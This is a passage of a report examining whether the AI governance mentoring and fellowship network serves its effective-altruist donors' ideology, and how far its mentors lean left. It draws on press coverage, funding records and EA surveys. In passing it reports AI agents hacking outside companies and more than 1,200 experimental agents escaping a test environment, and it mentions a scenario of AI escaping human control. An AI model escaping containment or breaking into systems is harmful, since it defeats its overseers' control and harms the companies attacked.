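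Another possibility is a separate programme that is open about whom it serves. Foundation for American Innovation's *Super Intelligence Policy Fellowship* (the Trump administration now calls AI "Super Intelligence") is for "conservative policy professionals". Horizon has partnered with the same think tank on a workshop. According to Horizon Institute for Public Service's *AI Innovation Security Policy Workshop* (2026), people who attended the previous year's workshop now work at or have ties to the White House science office, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute, among others. Newcomers can make conservative contacts at an event like this without anyone having to declare a party.

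## The charge that the mentoring network serves an ideology

Some critics think the network exists to spread its donors' beliefs, and that conservative mentors or a neutrality rule would therefore change little. The strongest version of their argument is that a few very rich people fear advanced AI will destroy humanity, and that they pay for the fellowships, many of the think tanks that host fellows, and much of the research that fellows read. Lawmakers know little about AI and rely on young experts whose salaries someone else pays. The donors' priorities can then become law without any voter having chosen them, even if every fellow is honest.

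Critics on the right add that these beliefs come from the left and would hold American industry back. Critics on the left think the beliefs protect technology billionaires and distract lawmakers from the harm AI already does. Both camps make factual claims about who pays whom, who used to work where, and which offices take fellows. They also make claims about intent, alleging that people in the network coordinate with one another and hide it. Grant records and CVs can settle most of the factual claims but provide little evidence about intent.

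### How the charge grew

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Another fellow had gone straight from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require AI developers to have a government licence. Critics told Politico that licensing would benefit OpenAI and Anthropic, two companies with ties to Open Philanthropy, because smaller rivals would struggle to comply.

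A follow-up from Politico, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, described a "small army of adherents" to EA who dominated Washington's approach to AI. Commentators on the left and right took up Politico's first report, and at this stage they largely agreed that the network served the AI companies. *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023), on the finance and politics blog Naked Capitalism, complained of policies that favoured Silicon Valley. The New American, a right-wing magazine, wrote that rich companies were paying to stir up fear of AI and get rules that helped their profits.

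The Washington Examiner covered much of the same material in November 2025. It linked Horizon to Jason Matheny through the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Matheny founded and where two Horizon leaders used to work. Matheny later became head of RAND and once sat on Horizon's advisory board. The Examiner also quoted Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who accused the AI industry of "inserting its staffers into Congress" and called this a conflict of interest. Politico had published the same remarks two years earlier, so they are not additional evidence.

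The newer material concerned export controls on advanced chips. Two fellows in Horizon's published profiles worked on these controls, and both later received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips.

Within days of the Examiner's report, David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, blamed public distrust of AI on a "Doomer Industrial Complex". *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) traces Sacks's argument to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation of AI or a moratorium. Weiss-Blatt argues that much of their money comes from a small circle of EA donors, who have given more than $1 billion.

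Sacks also accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would stifle its competitors, according to Gizmodo's *Trump AI Czar Is Trying to Take Down Anthropic AI*. In March 2026 he added that Biden's AI staff had gone to work there, a claim repeated by the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America (2026). The right's version of the charge now linked belief in AI doom to a company that stood to gain from that belief and to the Biden administration.

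### The campaign of September 2026

The administration took up the charge in mid-September 2026. AI agents had recently hacked outside companies, and the heads of several leading AI companies had called for slower development. On 14 September, Trump told Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax." On social media he compared the fears to "Russiagate" and to his own impeachments.

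Scribner's *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (2026) describes what followed over the next day or so. A Pentagon account on X posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". Emil Michael, the under secretary of defence for research and engineering, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Sacks, who had left his post but still advised Trump, again spoke of a Doomer Industrial Complex. Forlini reports that Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, has accused EA of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the military.

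On 17 September, *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) described how the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy. The same day, *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026) gave Examiner readers a similar account of the organisations warning about AI.

The Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) made a fuller argument on 21 September. The foundation, which campaigns against online censorship, compared AI safety to the earlier field of "counter-disinformation". It argued that in both fields "a partisan class of ostensibly neutral experts" used friends in government, industry and the press to become overseers of a technology. Its examples include an AI safety researcher who had once called for special measures against Trump's posts, and METR, an organisation that evaluates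 AI models, whose chief executive has favoured open borders. The comparison is a fair warning that experts can carry their politics from one field to the next. But the politics of two people are weak evidence about a whole field, and a belief in open borders has no obvious bearing on how METR tests a model.

That week a memo also began circulating in the White House. Some press reports called it a White House memo, but *Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) attributes it to a political adviser to Trump who does not work there. The adviser wrote that EA had "built the AI-doom pipeline" and put "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families", and counted Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, among the movement's founders. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, who built Open Philanthropy's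 AI programme. The adviser called such ties "the Anthropic knot".

Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk had also called for a slowdown. Sources told Curi and Caputo that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy target because of his politics and his focus on safety, and a senior official said he was "a little too weird" for Trump. Amodei was therefore targeted partly because of his party and personality. The campaign seems to have included very little about fellowships or mentors apart from the word "pipeline".

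Anthropic has distanced itself from EA. Daniela Amodei said in 2025 that she did not identify with the term, and her brother Dario denies being a member. However, *Time* magazine had found deep EA ties among the company's early staff and funders, and the Amodeis' statements do not change that history.

The argument continued through the autumn. eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), an AFP news agency report, described the movement's leaders as fairly cheerful in November. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, thought people were now curious about EA and that the movement could explain itself better.

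The campaign had produced few visible results by then. In a poll that Forlini cites, 63 percent of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. When ICNL's *Congressional Investigations*, a legal centre's tracker of inquiries into American nonprofits, was updated on 19 November, its latest entry was dated 13 October and concerned three groups allegedly linked to a businessman in Shanghai.

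### The complaint from the left

Critics on the left object mostly to what the network leaves out. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico in 2023 that the focus on speculative dangers was "almost like a caricature" of reality. She feared it would steer lawmakers away from bias, misinformation, copyright and privacy. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who co-wrote the Biden White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, thought Congress might turn its attention to AI only once and waste that chance on extinction risk.

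EA had spread at Stanford and other colleges, and Venkatasubramanian also called reaching students early a smart move, because "these are viewpoints that get locked in place for a long time".

In *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (2026), Greenwood makes the complaint through an analogy with drones. Aviation experts spent years studying whether drones would hit passenger jets or fall on people. Greenwood asks readers to imagine that the money for this research had instead gone to new graduates and eccentric bloggers who worried about superintelligent dogs growing thumbs and flying drones into people.

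The analogy assumes that the danger is absurd, which became harder to defend after AI agents broke into real companies. Greenwood's point about expertise is stronger, because a field that trains many of its own newcomers can easily undervalue people who spent their careers making aircraft or medicines safe.

It is hard to establish whether concern about catastrophic risks has crowded out concern about present harms. RAND's spokesman told Politico that analysts can and should discuss catastrophic risks alongside other effects of AI, and CSET noted that some of its researchers emphasise present harms. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Roytburg that most people feared cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that billionaires talk about. Lost jobs and harm to children have also been central to the populist case against AI companies, so present harms remain a political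 issue.

Raji's stronger argument is about resources. In September 2023 the American Civil Liberties Union, Public Citizen and other groups held a briefing in Congress on AI and civil rights, which Senator Cory Booker attended. Raji thought that this loose alliance could not match a network so well funded and, in her words, "so homogenous in their ideology". If she was right about the money, a newcomer who wanted to work on discrimination by AI systems probably had fewer paid places available.

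The left also suspects that the network protects its donors' wealth. Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argues in *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* that Silicon Valley's elite embraced EA because it justified the oligarchy they wanted to build. The network's donors do have financial links to AI companies. Altman led a $50 million investment in Dustin Moskovitz's software company, Asana, in 2016, and Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million the next year. Moskovitz took part in a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. By 2023 Luke Muehlhauser, Open Philanthropy's senior programme officer for AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board.

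Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy, and Open Philanthropy said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. These are good answers to the suspicion of personal greed, but if the profits go to philanthropy, Moskovitz's future giving depends partly on how well Anthropic does. That conflict of interest matters more now that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public.

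The dispute over licensing suggests that the companies' interests were complicated. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden OpenAI and Anthropic and spare smaller firms. Venkatasubramanian thought such limits would put the leading companies in the best position. Altman of OpenAI urged Congress to require licences, while Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed them because the idea "looks like picking winners". Congress has not adopted the scheme.

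Another criticism comes from inside AI safety. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. Sacks accuses much the same people of trying to hold AI back. Both can cite the same investments, marriages and former jobs as evidence, so these ties alone do not establish a motive.

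### Funders, employers and placements

The claims about shared funders are mostly accurate. Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and $42 million more in 2021. In 2023 it gave RAND $5.5 million for work on AI risk and $10 million for biosecurity, and let Matheny decide how to spend both. RAND and CSET replied that funders have no control over their conclusions.

Unlike CSET, RAND did not depend almost entirely on money from EA donors. Foundation for Freedom Online criticizes RAND for getting more than half of its funding from the federal government. That makes it hard to describe RAND as controlled by EA donors, even if they paid for much of its early work on AI risk.

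The largest spending totals in circulation cover much more than AI. The right-wing Bull Moose Project counted $5.9 billion in spending over six years, which includes left-of-centre causes, grants to nonprofits and lobbying, according to the Washington Examiner. A New York Post article quoted in Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing* puts the amount for candidates, "dark money" groups and AI safety organisations together at about $611 million, roughly a tenth of the total. Robinson told AFP that global health and development had received much more EA money than AI for many years.

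People also move between the same employers. Matheny went from CSET to the Biden White House and then to RAND, and in September 2023 he became a trustee of the trust that helps govern Anthropic. Jeff Alstott worked with him in the White House and joined him at RAND. Small policy fields often look like this because few people have the expertise. But a newcomer's mentor, next employer and reference may all know one another and have all received money from the same donor.

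Nobody disputes the placements. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets nonprofits pay people who work in government. TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also fund fellows in Congress. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that Horizon's fellows would help with "drafting legislation".

It is much harder to show that a fellow changed a policy. Heinrich's spokesperson said the senator decides his own policy, and Young's said his fellow had little to do with AI. Banks's office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether its fellow had shaped the chip bill. Defence hawks wanted export controls anyway, so Banks might well have introduced the bill without a fellow.

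Stretton proposes keeping fellows away from any issue in which their funder has a policy interest. That would remove the conflict, but it would also stop Horizon's AI specialists from working on AI, which is what offices want them to do.

### Coordination

The evidence for coordination consists mostly of these same ties. Weiss-Blatt calls the movement "top down" rather than grassroots. Adelstein told Roytburg that the reality was "more fragmented and less sinister". Weiss-Blatt's map includes university labs, nonprofits and blogs, which may share a vocabulary without taking instructions from anyone.

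*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), published in the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, makes the most detailed case for this charge. Its account starts on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face disclosed that more than 1,200 experimental agents had escaped from a test environment. Two days later Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that called on the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter.

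Wang sees a "premeditated effort" by effective altruists and looks for evidence of it in the careers of Guidelight's leaders. One, Page Hedley, has had an account on the EA Forum since 2015, spoke at an EA conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy. The other, Steven Adler, gave money to a political committee with indirect funding from Anthropic. He had also worked at the Roots of Progress Institute, which is better known for promoting technology than for warning about its dangers.

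Hedley's connection to EA is clear, and Adler's is rather weak. Neither shows that anyone planned the campaign before the agents escaped. People who already know one another can write a letter in a week, and campaigners for any cause try to use events. Messages or plans from before 21 July would be much better evidence of advance planning.

In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) makes a similar argument about Coxon, a researcher who left Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill everyone. Goertzel, who has long worked on building artificial general intelligence, thinks an organised group helped Coxon time his warning and reach the press. He also accepts that Coxon's fear seems heartfelt, which could be true even if Coxon had help with publicity.

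The accusers have organised backing of their own. Pixel Envy notes that the Bull Moose Project shares an address and financial connections with the Conservative Partnership Institute, to which Trump gave $1 million. The New York Post's article on the Bull Moose Project's findings quoted the head of Build American AI without mentioning who funds that group. Build American AI belongs to Leading the Future, a political committee that raised $125 million in a year from donors including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman. One marketing agency offered influencers $5,000 a video to spread Build American AI's message about China. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First. These ties do not make the accusations false, but shared donors and addresses are evidently normal on both sides.

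Sacks goes further and argues that EA money created the public's distrust of AI. He cites polling in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The two countries also differ in their governments, press and economies, so comparing them does not show how much a few foundations affected public opinion.

The people who now want AI companies under control are also too varied to belong to one movement. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Bannon, Bernie Sanders, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader endorsed the same declaration of priorities for AI policy, as did labour unions and a conservative think tank. Many of these signatories do not share the fear of extinction, so the declaration is better evidence of widespread distrust of AI companies than of agreement with EA.

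EA's defenders reply that the movement has no leader or spokesperson. Sjir Hoeijmakers, who heads the giving platform Giving What We Can, told AFP that this was a good thing, even if "sometimes the story doesn't get told". The defence is weaker than it sounds, because a dominant funder can steer a field without giving orders. Applicants learn what the funder likes, and the programmes that share its concerns are the ones that grow. Even without a plot, Coefficient's large share of the funding could explain much of the similarity that critics notice.

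### Concealment

There is less evidence of concealment, but it is more specific. In April 2023 Alstott emailed a detailed proposal for licensing AI to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organisations that eBay's founder established. He wrote that he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers from both parties, and asked the recipients to "keep this document and attribution off the public internet". RAND confirmed the email to Politico and said the proposal was not yet final. That is an ordinary reason to withhold a draft, but congressional staffers had reportedly already seen this one, while the public had no way of knowing who was behind it.

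Open Philanthropy described the selection of Horizon's first fellows in a Google document last updated in August 2022. It wrote that the programme would consider people who shared its interests in "global catastrophic risks and technology's long-term impacts", but also that it valued "ideological diversity" and did not expect candidates to hold any particular worldview. By October 2023, Horizon's description of the fellowship did not include the passage about shared interests, and Horizon was saying that it did not screen for beliefs about long-term risk.

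Horizon may have hidden the criterion or dropped it when it became independent. The second seems more likely, because some safety advocates complain bitterly that its fellows do not worry enough about extinction. EA's website advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, but Binghamton University advertises the programme too, so the movement is not its only source of applicants.

Horizon and its first funder were least open about money. Zwetsloot did not answer when Politico asked what share of Horizon's funding came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much it had spent on fellows since the first $3 million. The Washington Examiner later found that millions more had come through the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which passes on gifts from wealthy technology donors.

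David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who long chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked for "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He compared Horizon to an imaginary foundation that placed foreign-policy experts in Congress on behalf of AIPAC, the pro-Israel lobby.

Journalism offers a model for such disclosure. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* raised similar concerns about the Tarbell Center, which pays the salaries of journalists who cover AI. Tarbell gave much the same answer as Horizon, that it selects fellows on merit and leaves the work to the host. But NBC, which hosted a fellow, had also told its audience that Tarbell paid the fellow and that the Future of Life Institute partly funded Tarbell. Congressional offices could disclose who funds their fellows in the same way,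 and Horizon could publish each donor's contribution every year.

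## How far the network leans to the left

No published survey appears to have asked AI governance mentors about their politics. Critics and defenders of the network mostly assume that most mentors lean left. They are probably right, but the evidence comes from related groups such as effective altruists, technical AI safety researchers and professors. Many mentors belong to one of these groups, but none closely matches mentors as a whole.

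### Surveys of effective altruists

The largest source of data is the EA Survey, which the research organisation Rethink Priorities runs every year or two. The latest survey, at the end of 2024, had 2,078 respondents. About 70 percent leaned left, 12 percent were in the centre and 4.5 percent leaned right. Another 7 percent called themselves libertarian, which was a separate option from the left–right scale.

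The previous wave was larger and leaned further left. *EA Survey 2022* (Sleegers and Moss) had 3,567 respondents; 36.8 percent chose "left", 39.8 percent chose "centre-left", and only 2.9 percent were right of centre. A later breakdown implies that about 8 percent were in the centre, 6 percent were libertarians, and fewer than 1 percent chose "right".

One reader suspected that the left's share had fallen because leftists quit after the movement's scandals. Rethink Priorities could check this because some people gave the same email address in both years. Leftists were about as likely as centrists to drop out of the data. But 52 of the 520 left-leaning people who answered both times had moved to the centre, the right or another label, while only 2 of 54 centrists had moved left. Much of the fall therefore seems to come from people changing how they describe themselves.

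Respondents are volunteers. Rethink Priorities invites anyone who is engaged with effective altruism, "however loosely", and encourages people to share the link. Nobody knows the make-up of the whole movement, so nobody can say how representative the sample is, though Rethink Priorities suspects that it under-represents less committed people. *EA Survey 2024* warns in its results on geography that local organisers can also inflate the response from their own city. The same results show a growing share of respondents in Washington, perhaps because more respondents work on policy.

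For a study of mentors, the breadth of the sample matters more than the missing casual members. The sample includes people who work on malaria or animal welfare, and most respondents live outside the United States. Among American respondents, 77 percent leaned left and 2.1 percent leaned right, so the total is little affected by differences in what Scandinavians and Americans mean by "leftist", which one reader raised as an objection.

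### AE Studio's survey

AE Studio, the consultancy that later briefed Republican lawmakers, ran separate surveys of about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers in 2024. The effective altruists all spent more than five hours a week on an EA cause other than technical alignment. According to *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, about 80 percent of them called themselves progressive to some extent, compared with 55 percent of the alignment researchers. Two of the effective altruists and four of the researchers called themselves conservative.

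These six people are the basis for the claim in *Making a conservative case for alignment* that more than 98 percent of those surveyed identified as something other than conservative. The figure is correct but easy to misread as the share on the left. Nearly half of the alignment researchers did not call themselves progressive either, and many respondents wrote in their own labels, which AE Studio grouped under "Other". The write-up summarises the answers without quoting the question. The anonymised data and the code in the *alignment survey dashboard* are public, so anyone can group the answers differently.

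AE Studio probably found even fewer people on the right than Rethink Priorities did because of the choice of label, since people on the centre-right may not think of themselves as conservatives. Two conservatives out of 250 is 0.8 percent, close to the share of respondents to the 2022 EA Survey who chose plain "right".

AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents through posts on the EA Forum and LessWrong, and gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. The most popular choice for the donations was AI Safety Camp, a training programme that was short of money. One participant, who had heard about the survey through the camp, wondered whether people like them, who were not sure they counted as alignment researchers, had skewed the sample. AE Studio replied that only 7 of 124 respondents had mentioned the camp, that about 80 percent had funding for their work, and that three-quarters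 had done it for more than a year.

The participant had a point about policy views, however. Around 55 percent of researchers who had published a paper supported pausing AI development or slowing it dramatically, compared with around 75 percent of those who had not. Most mentors are senior, and a more senior sample could well answer differently on policy.

Rethink Priorities also challenged the results, though not the political ones. AE Studio had found that effective altruists rated global health and animal welfare as more promising causes than AI risk. Rethink Priorities' own data, which included more than 500 employees of EA organisations, showed that the most involved people prioritised AI and biosecurity. AE Studio replied that its sample was also highly engaged, and that it had asked how promising each cause was, not how much money it should get. It then softened a headline on the EA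 Forum that had called effective altruists "lukewarm" about longtermism, the view that the far future deserves great moral weight.

This dispute raises some doubt about who answered AE Studio's survey. But although the two organisations disagreed about causes, they found nearly the same political lean, 80 percent in one sample and 77 percent in the other. This makes the lean more credible, though both organisations reached people partly through the same forum, so their samples could share the same bias.

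### Coding a list of mentors

A researcher could also start from the mentor lists that programmes publish. They would record what each mentor works on, who employs them and what public offices they have held, and then look for signs of party affiliation.

The governance track at MATS shows how much this can reveal. Two versions of its web page from 2026 describe 13 different streams, which fall roughly into four groups by subject:

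- **International security (4 streams):** export controls and data centre inspections, the verification of AI agreements, the risk of military escalation, and coordination between China and the West.
- **Testing and safeguards (4):** dangerous capabilities, auditing standards, open-weight models and AI incidents, and the safety of AI agents.
- **Government and institutions (3):** congressional oversight, policies to have ready for a future crisis or political opening, and better collective reasoning.
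- **Economics (2):** federal insurance against AI disasters, and the danger that people lose their economic power to AI.

A reader would struggle to guess the mentors' party from this list. Defence hawks could have written much of the first group, and no stream is mainly about discrimination, misinformation or copyright, which left-wing critics accuse the field of neglecting. The stream on congressional oversight is about how Congress can check an executive branch that uses AI. This could be read as a response to Trump, but conservatives also have a long tradition of wanting to limit executive power.

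The mentors' employers provide a little more information. Mauricio Baker works at RAND, a think tank, and Saad Siddiqui's MATS mentor profile lists him as a senior AI policy researcher at the Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit. Peter Henderson leads a university research group, and another stream in MATS's listing belongs to the Future of Life Foundation, also a nonprofit. None of these employers is an arm of a political party, and four cases are too few for a percentage.

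A longer set of biographies from other MATS tracks, mainly biosecurity, illustrates a fuller count. Of ten mentors, three work at Coefficient Giving, four at companies or young biosecurity ventures, two at nonprofits and one at Oxford. Only one mentions a job in politics, as a staffer in the German parliament, and none mentions a job in the US government.

This count is a fairly good measure of how many mentors are close to EA's main funder (30 percent of this small group), but a poor measure of their politics. Nearly a third of effective altruists do not lean left, so even a job at Coefficient Giving does not show that a particular mentor does. Mentors from Wales or Germany may have no American party affiliation, and biographies rarely include private views.

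Past government jobs are a better clue to a person's politics when there are any, but using them takes more research than it seems to. For Amanda El-Dakhakhni, the IAPS mentor who worked in the Senate and the White House, a coder would have to find out which senator and which president she served. For the former senior Army official in IAPS's *2026 AI Policy Fellows*, the coder would have to find out which president was in office. A career official may also have served presidents of both parties.

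### Comparison with other groups

Whether the lean is unusual depends on whom the network is compared with. Just after the 2024 presidential election, YouGov's *Political Viewpoint* (2024) asked 3,288 adult US citizens to place themselves on a scale from far left to far right. The table combines the categories on each side of the centre.

| Group | Left of centre | Centre | Right of centre |
|---|---|---|---|
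| EA Survey, 2024 | 70% | 12% | 4.5% |
| EA Survey, 2022 | 77% | about 8% | 3% |
| Harris voters (YouGov) | 61% | 22% | 10% |
| All US adult citizens (YouGov) | 26% | 24% | 34% |

Effective altruists were more left-leaning than people who had just voted for Kamala Harris. The scales differ because YouGov let people answer "not sure" and did not offer "libertarian". But excluding the 7 percent of Harris voters who were unsure raises the group's left-leaning share only to about 66 percent.

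Comparing a young and highly educated field with all American adults is unfair, so Rethink Priorities has looked at closer comparison groups. Among Americans aged 18 to 29, 34 percent call themselves liberal and 23 percent conservative. Among people with postgraduate education, the figures are 36 and 27 percent. Both groups lean left by less than two to one, whereas the ratio among American effective altruists was about 37 to one.

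A 2016 study by Mitchell Langbert, Anthony Quain and Daniel Klein found 11.5 registered Democrats for every registered Republican among professors in five subjects at 40 leading American universities. The ratio was 8.6 to one in law and 4.5 to one in economics, two of the subjects from which AI governance draws people. Party registration is not the same as ideology, and the figures are a decade old. Still, a mentor network drawn only from law faculties would have a large Democratic majority even if no effective altruists were involved.

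Comparable figures for think-tank staff are scarcer. A researcher could fill part of the gap by searching political donation records for each American mentor, because campaigns must report the name and employer of anyone who gives them more than $200 in an election cycle. But most people never give that much, and foreign citizens without permanent residence cannot legally donate. Some people who care about AI safety give to candidates of either party who support it, so a donation to a Republican might reflect a mentor's strategy more than their politics. The records are more informative about the network's largest donors. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, for example, pledged $20 million to help Democrats in the 2016 election.

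These figures suggest that, outside programmes designed for conservatives, well over half of AI governance mentors lean left and perhaps fewer than one in ten lean right. This is a guess based on data about other groups, and it is least reliable for mentors who came from the military or the intelligence agencies.

### Why the network leans left

The network leans left partly because more people on the left hear about the field. Rethink Priorities found that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had heard of effective altruism. Recruiting through existing contacts passes this imbalance on to new members.

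Age and education add to this, but not enough to explain the network's lean. Generation Z has about 1.8 Democrats for every Republican, and people with postgraduate education include about 1.3 liberals for every conservative. Multiplying these ratios by the two-to-one gap in awareness gives only about five to one, even though the factors overlap and some of their effect is counted twice. Elite universities do not explain the rest either, since only about 30 percent of the 2024 respondents who named a university had attended one of the world's top 25.

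Religion may matter more. In 2022 about 80 percent of respondents were atheist, agnostic or otherwise non-religious, compared with around three in ten American adults. Non-religious Americans vote heavily for Democrats. A fair comparison group would be people who are young, highly educated and secular. They would probably lean left much more strongly than people with only one of those traits, though perhaps still by less than 37 to one.

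Some readers of *EA Survey 2022* thought the label "left" was misleading. One argued that educated urban professionals call themselves "left" to show which group they belong to, and that most effective altruists really believe in technocratic liberalism, a faith in markets and expert government that moderate Republicans once shared. This is probably partly true, but it does not explain why more than a third of respondents chose "left" when "centre-left" was available.

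Differences in values are a more direct explanation. AE Studio surveyed effective altruists and alignment researchers on moral foundations and found that both groups put little weight on tradition. Effective altruists scored higher on compassion and alignment researchers on liberty, which covers personal freedom and resistance to government control. This fits the finding that alignment researchers were less progressive but hardly more conservative.

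It also supports the critic who thought EA's values were fundamentally liberal. But people can worry about AI without sharing those values. One reader pointed out that an AI catastrophe would harm a conservative's own family and nation as much as anyone else's, and thought religious conservatives might be more suspicious than average of AI and large technology companies. If that is right, conservative mentors are scarce less because of the subject than because of how people come to it, and programmes that recruited outside EA could expect to find more of them.

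The remaining explanation is that conservatives feel unwelcome. A centre-right libertarian reader argued that many people would treat such a large imbalance in race or sex as evidence of discrimination, and asked why politics should be different. The comparison is a fair reason to investigate, but the imbalance doesn't prove that members treat conservatives badly, because an imbalance can arise before anyone joins.

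Weak evidence suggests that conservatives are harder to retain. Of the 79 right-leaning people in the 2022 survey whom Rethink Priorities could have traced, 85 percent did not reappear in 2024, compared with 75 percent of left-leaning people. With so few right-leaning people, the difference could easily be due to chance. Anyone who skipped the 2024 survey or used a new email address would also count as missing.

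An imbalance can persist even where nobody discriminates, because people tend to form ties with others like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. A conservative who visits a programme and meets no other conservatives may reasonably conclude that it is meant for someone else. Another reader guessed that the few people on the right also kept quieter about their views, which made the movement look even more left-wing than it was. If so, newcomers could overestimate how much their mentors agree.

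Replying to the readers' comments, Moss proposed experiments that could separate some of these explanations. One would describe effective altruism to conservatives and liberals in several ways and compare their interest. Another would have some people read about an EA conference where the attendees were all prominently liberal, and others about one that included conservatives. If conservatives who read the second version were much more interested, the lack of people like them would be a large part of the problem. If they were still uninterested, values would be a better explanation. The same design would work with an advertisement for a governance fellowship.

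### What a decisive survey would ask

The easiest improvement would be to use existing data. In the 2024 EA Survey, 12.8 percent of highly engaged respondents and 7.2 percent of the others named government and policy as their main career strategy. That suggests a couple of hundred people, perhaps half or fewer of them in the United States. Rethink Priorities offers to run extra analyses on request, so it could report this group's politics separately. The result would still leave out mentors with no connection to effective altruism.

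A proper survey would start from a complete list of mentors at programmes such as MATS, IAPS, GovAI and Horizon, including the officials and congressional staff who supervise Horizon's fellows. It would also report how many of them responded. An outside polling organisation should run it and publish only combined results, because a programme's lone conservative would otherwise be easy to identify.

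The questions should cover party registration and recent votes as well as ideology, and at least one should use YouGov's wording so that mentors can be compared with the public. A single left–right scale would not be enough, because AI divides the right in ways that such a scale would hide. *A political spectrograph* (Sabin-Miller, McGrath and Eisenberg) also questions whether one dimension can describe Americans' ideology. Separate questions on economic policy, social issues, China and AI regulation would distinguish a free-market libertarian from a national conservative.

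Mentors should also say where they are citizens, whether they have worked for an elected official or a political appointee, and, if so, from which party. The most useful question for a newcomer may be how many people in Republican and in Democratic offices the mentor could call this week on a fellow's behalf. A left-leaning mentor who spent ten years on a bipartisan committee might have more such contacts than a conservative who has always worked in Berkeley.

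## What newcomers take from their mentors' politics

Even if well over half of AI governance mentors lean left, newcomers may not adopt much of their politics, because fellowships are short and few mentors try to change newcomers' views. But a mentor's outlook can affect who gets a place, what newcomers work on and read, how the mentor corrects their drafts, and whom they meet, without either of them mentioning politics.

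### The routes

Newcomers go through selection before their mentors can influence them. MATS mainly looks for strong motivation to contribute to AI safety, along with technical aptitude, research potential or relevant experience. Asking for that motivation is reasonable for a safety programme, but it favours people who already think advanced AI is dangerous. Someone who worries mostly about heavy-handed regulation would find it harder to qualify. Mentors add their own criteria, some of which could help conservatives. For example, one mentor who works on foresight lists national-security experience or connections among the backgrounds they are interested in.

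Mentors also influence the choice of project. In the strategy and forecasting track at MATS, some mentors want work that builds on *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems speed up AI research and may soon escape human control. Fellows can criticise the scenario but will still spend the whole programme thinking about it. Another mentor offers a few broad directions, then helps narrow the project using a personal sense of what is "tractable and high-value". This is not partisan in itself, but a libertarian and a social democrat would often disagree about which new laws have high value.

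Reading recommendations are probably the least visible way mentors pass on their politics. A mentor who recommends three papers on extinction risk and none on the cost of regulation influences the newcomer's idea of what a serious person in the field has to know. The newcomer may not notice the gap, because they don't yet know what else there is to read.

The best experimental evidence concerns the correction of drafts, though it comes from peer review and not from mentoring. Borjas and Breznau (2026) describe two experiments in *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*. In the older one, psychologists reviewed one of two manuscripts that were identical except for the conclusion. One version concluded that student activists who had occupied a campus building had higher well-being than other students, and the other that their well-being was lower. Left-leaning reviewers rated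 the first version more highly. In the later experiment, Norwegian researchers judged a fictitious study of relations between a majority and minorities. Those who happened to get a version with a left-liberal conclusion rated the research design more highly, although it was the same in both versions.

A mentor reviewing a fellow's draft could easily ask for more evidence only where the conclusion is unwelcome. The fellow would then learn which claims need defending and which ones everybody accepts.

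Mentors' introductions may have the longest effect on fellows. Fellows can forget a reading list, but the first few people they meet in Washington often introduce them to the next few, and mentors can introduce fellows only to people they already know.

### One project under two mentors

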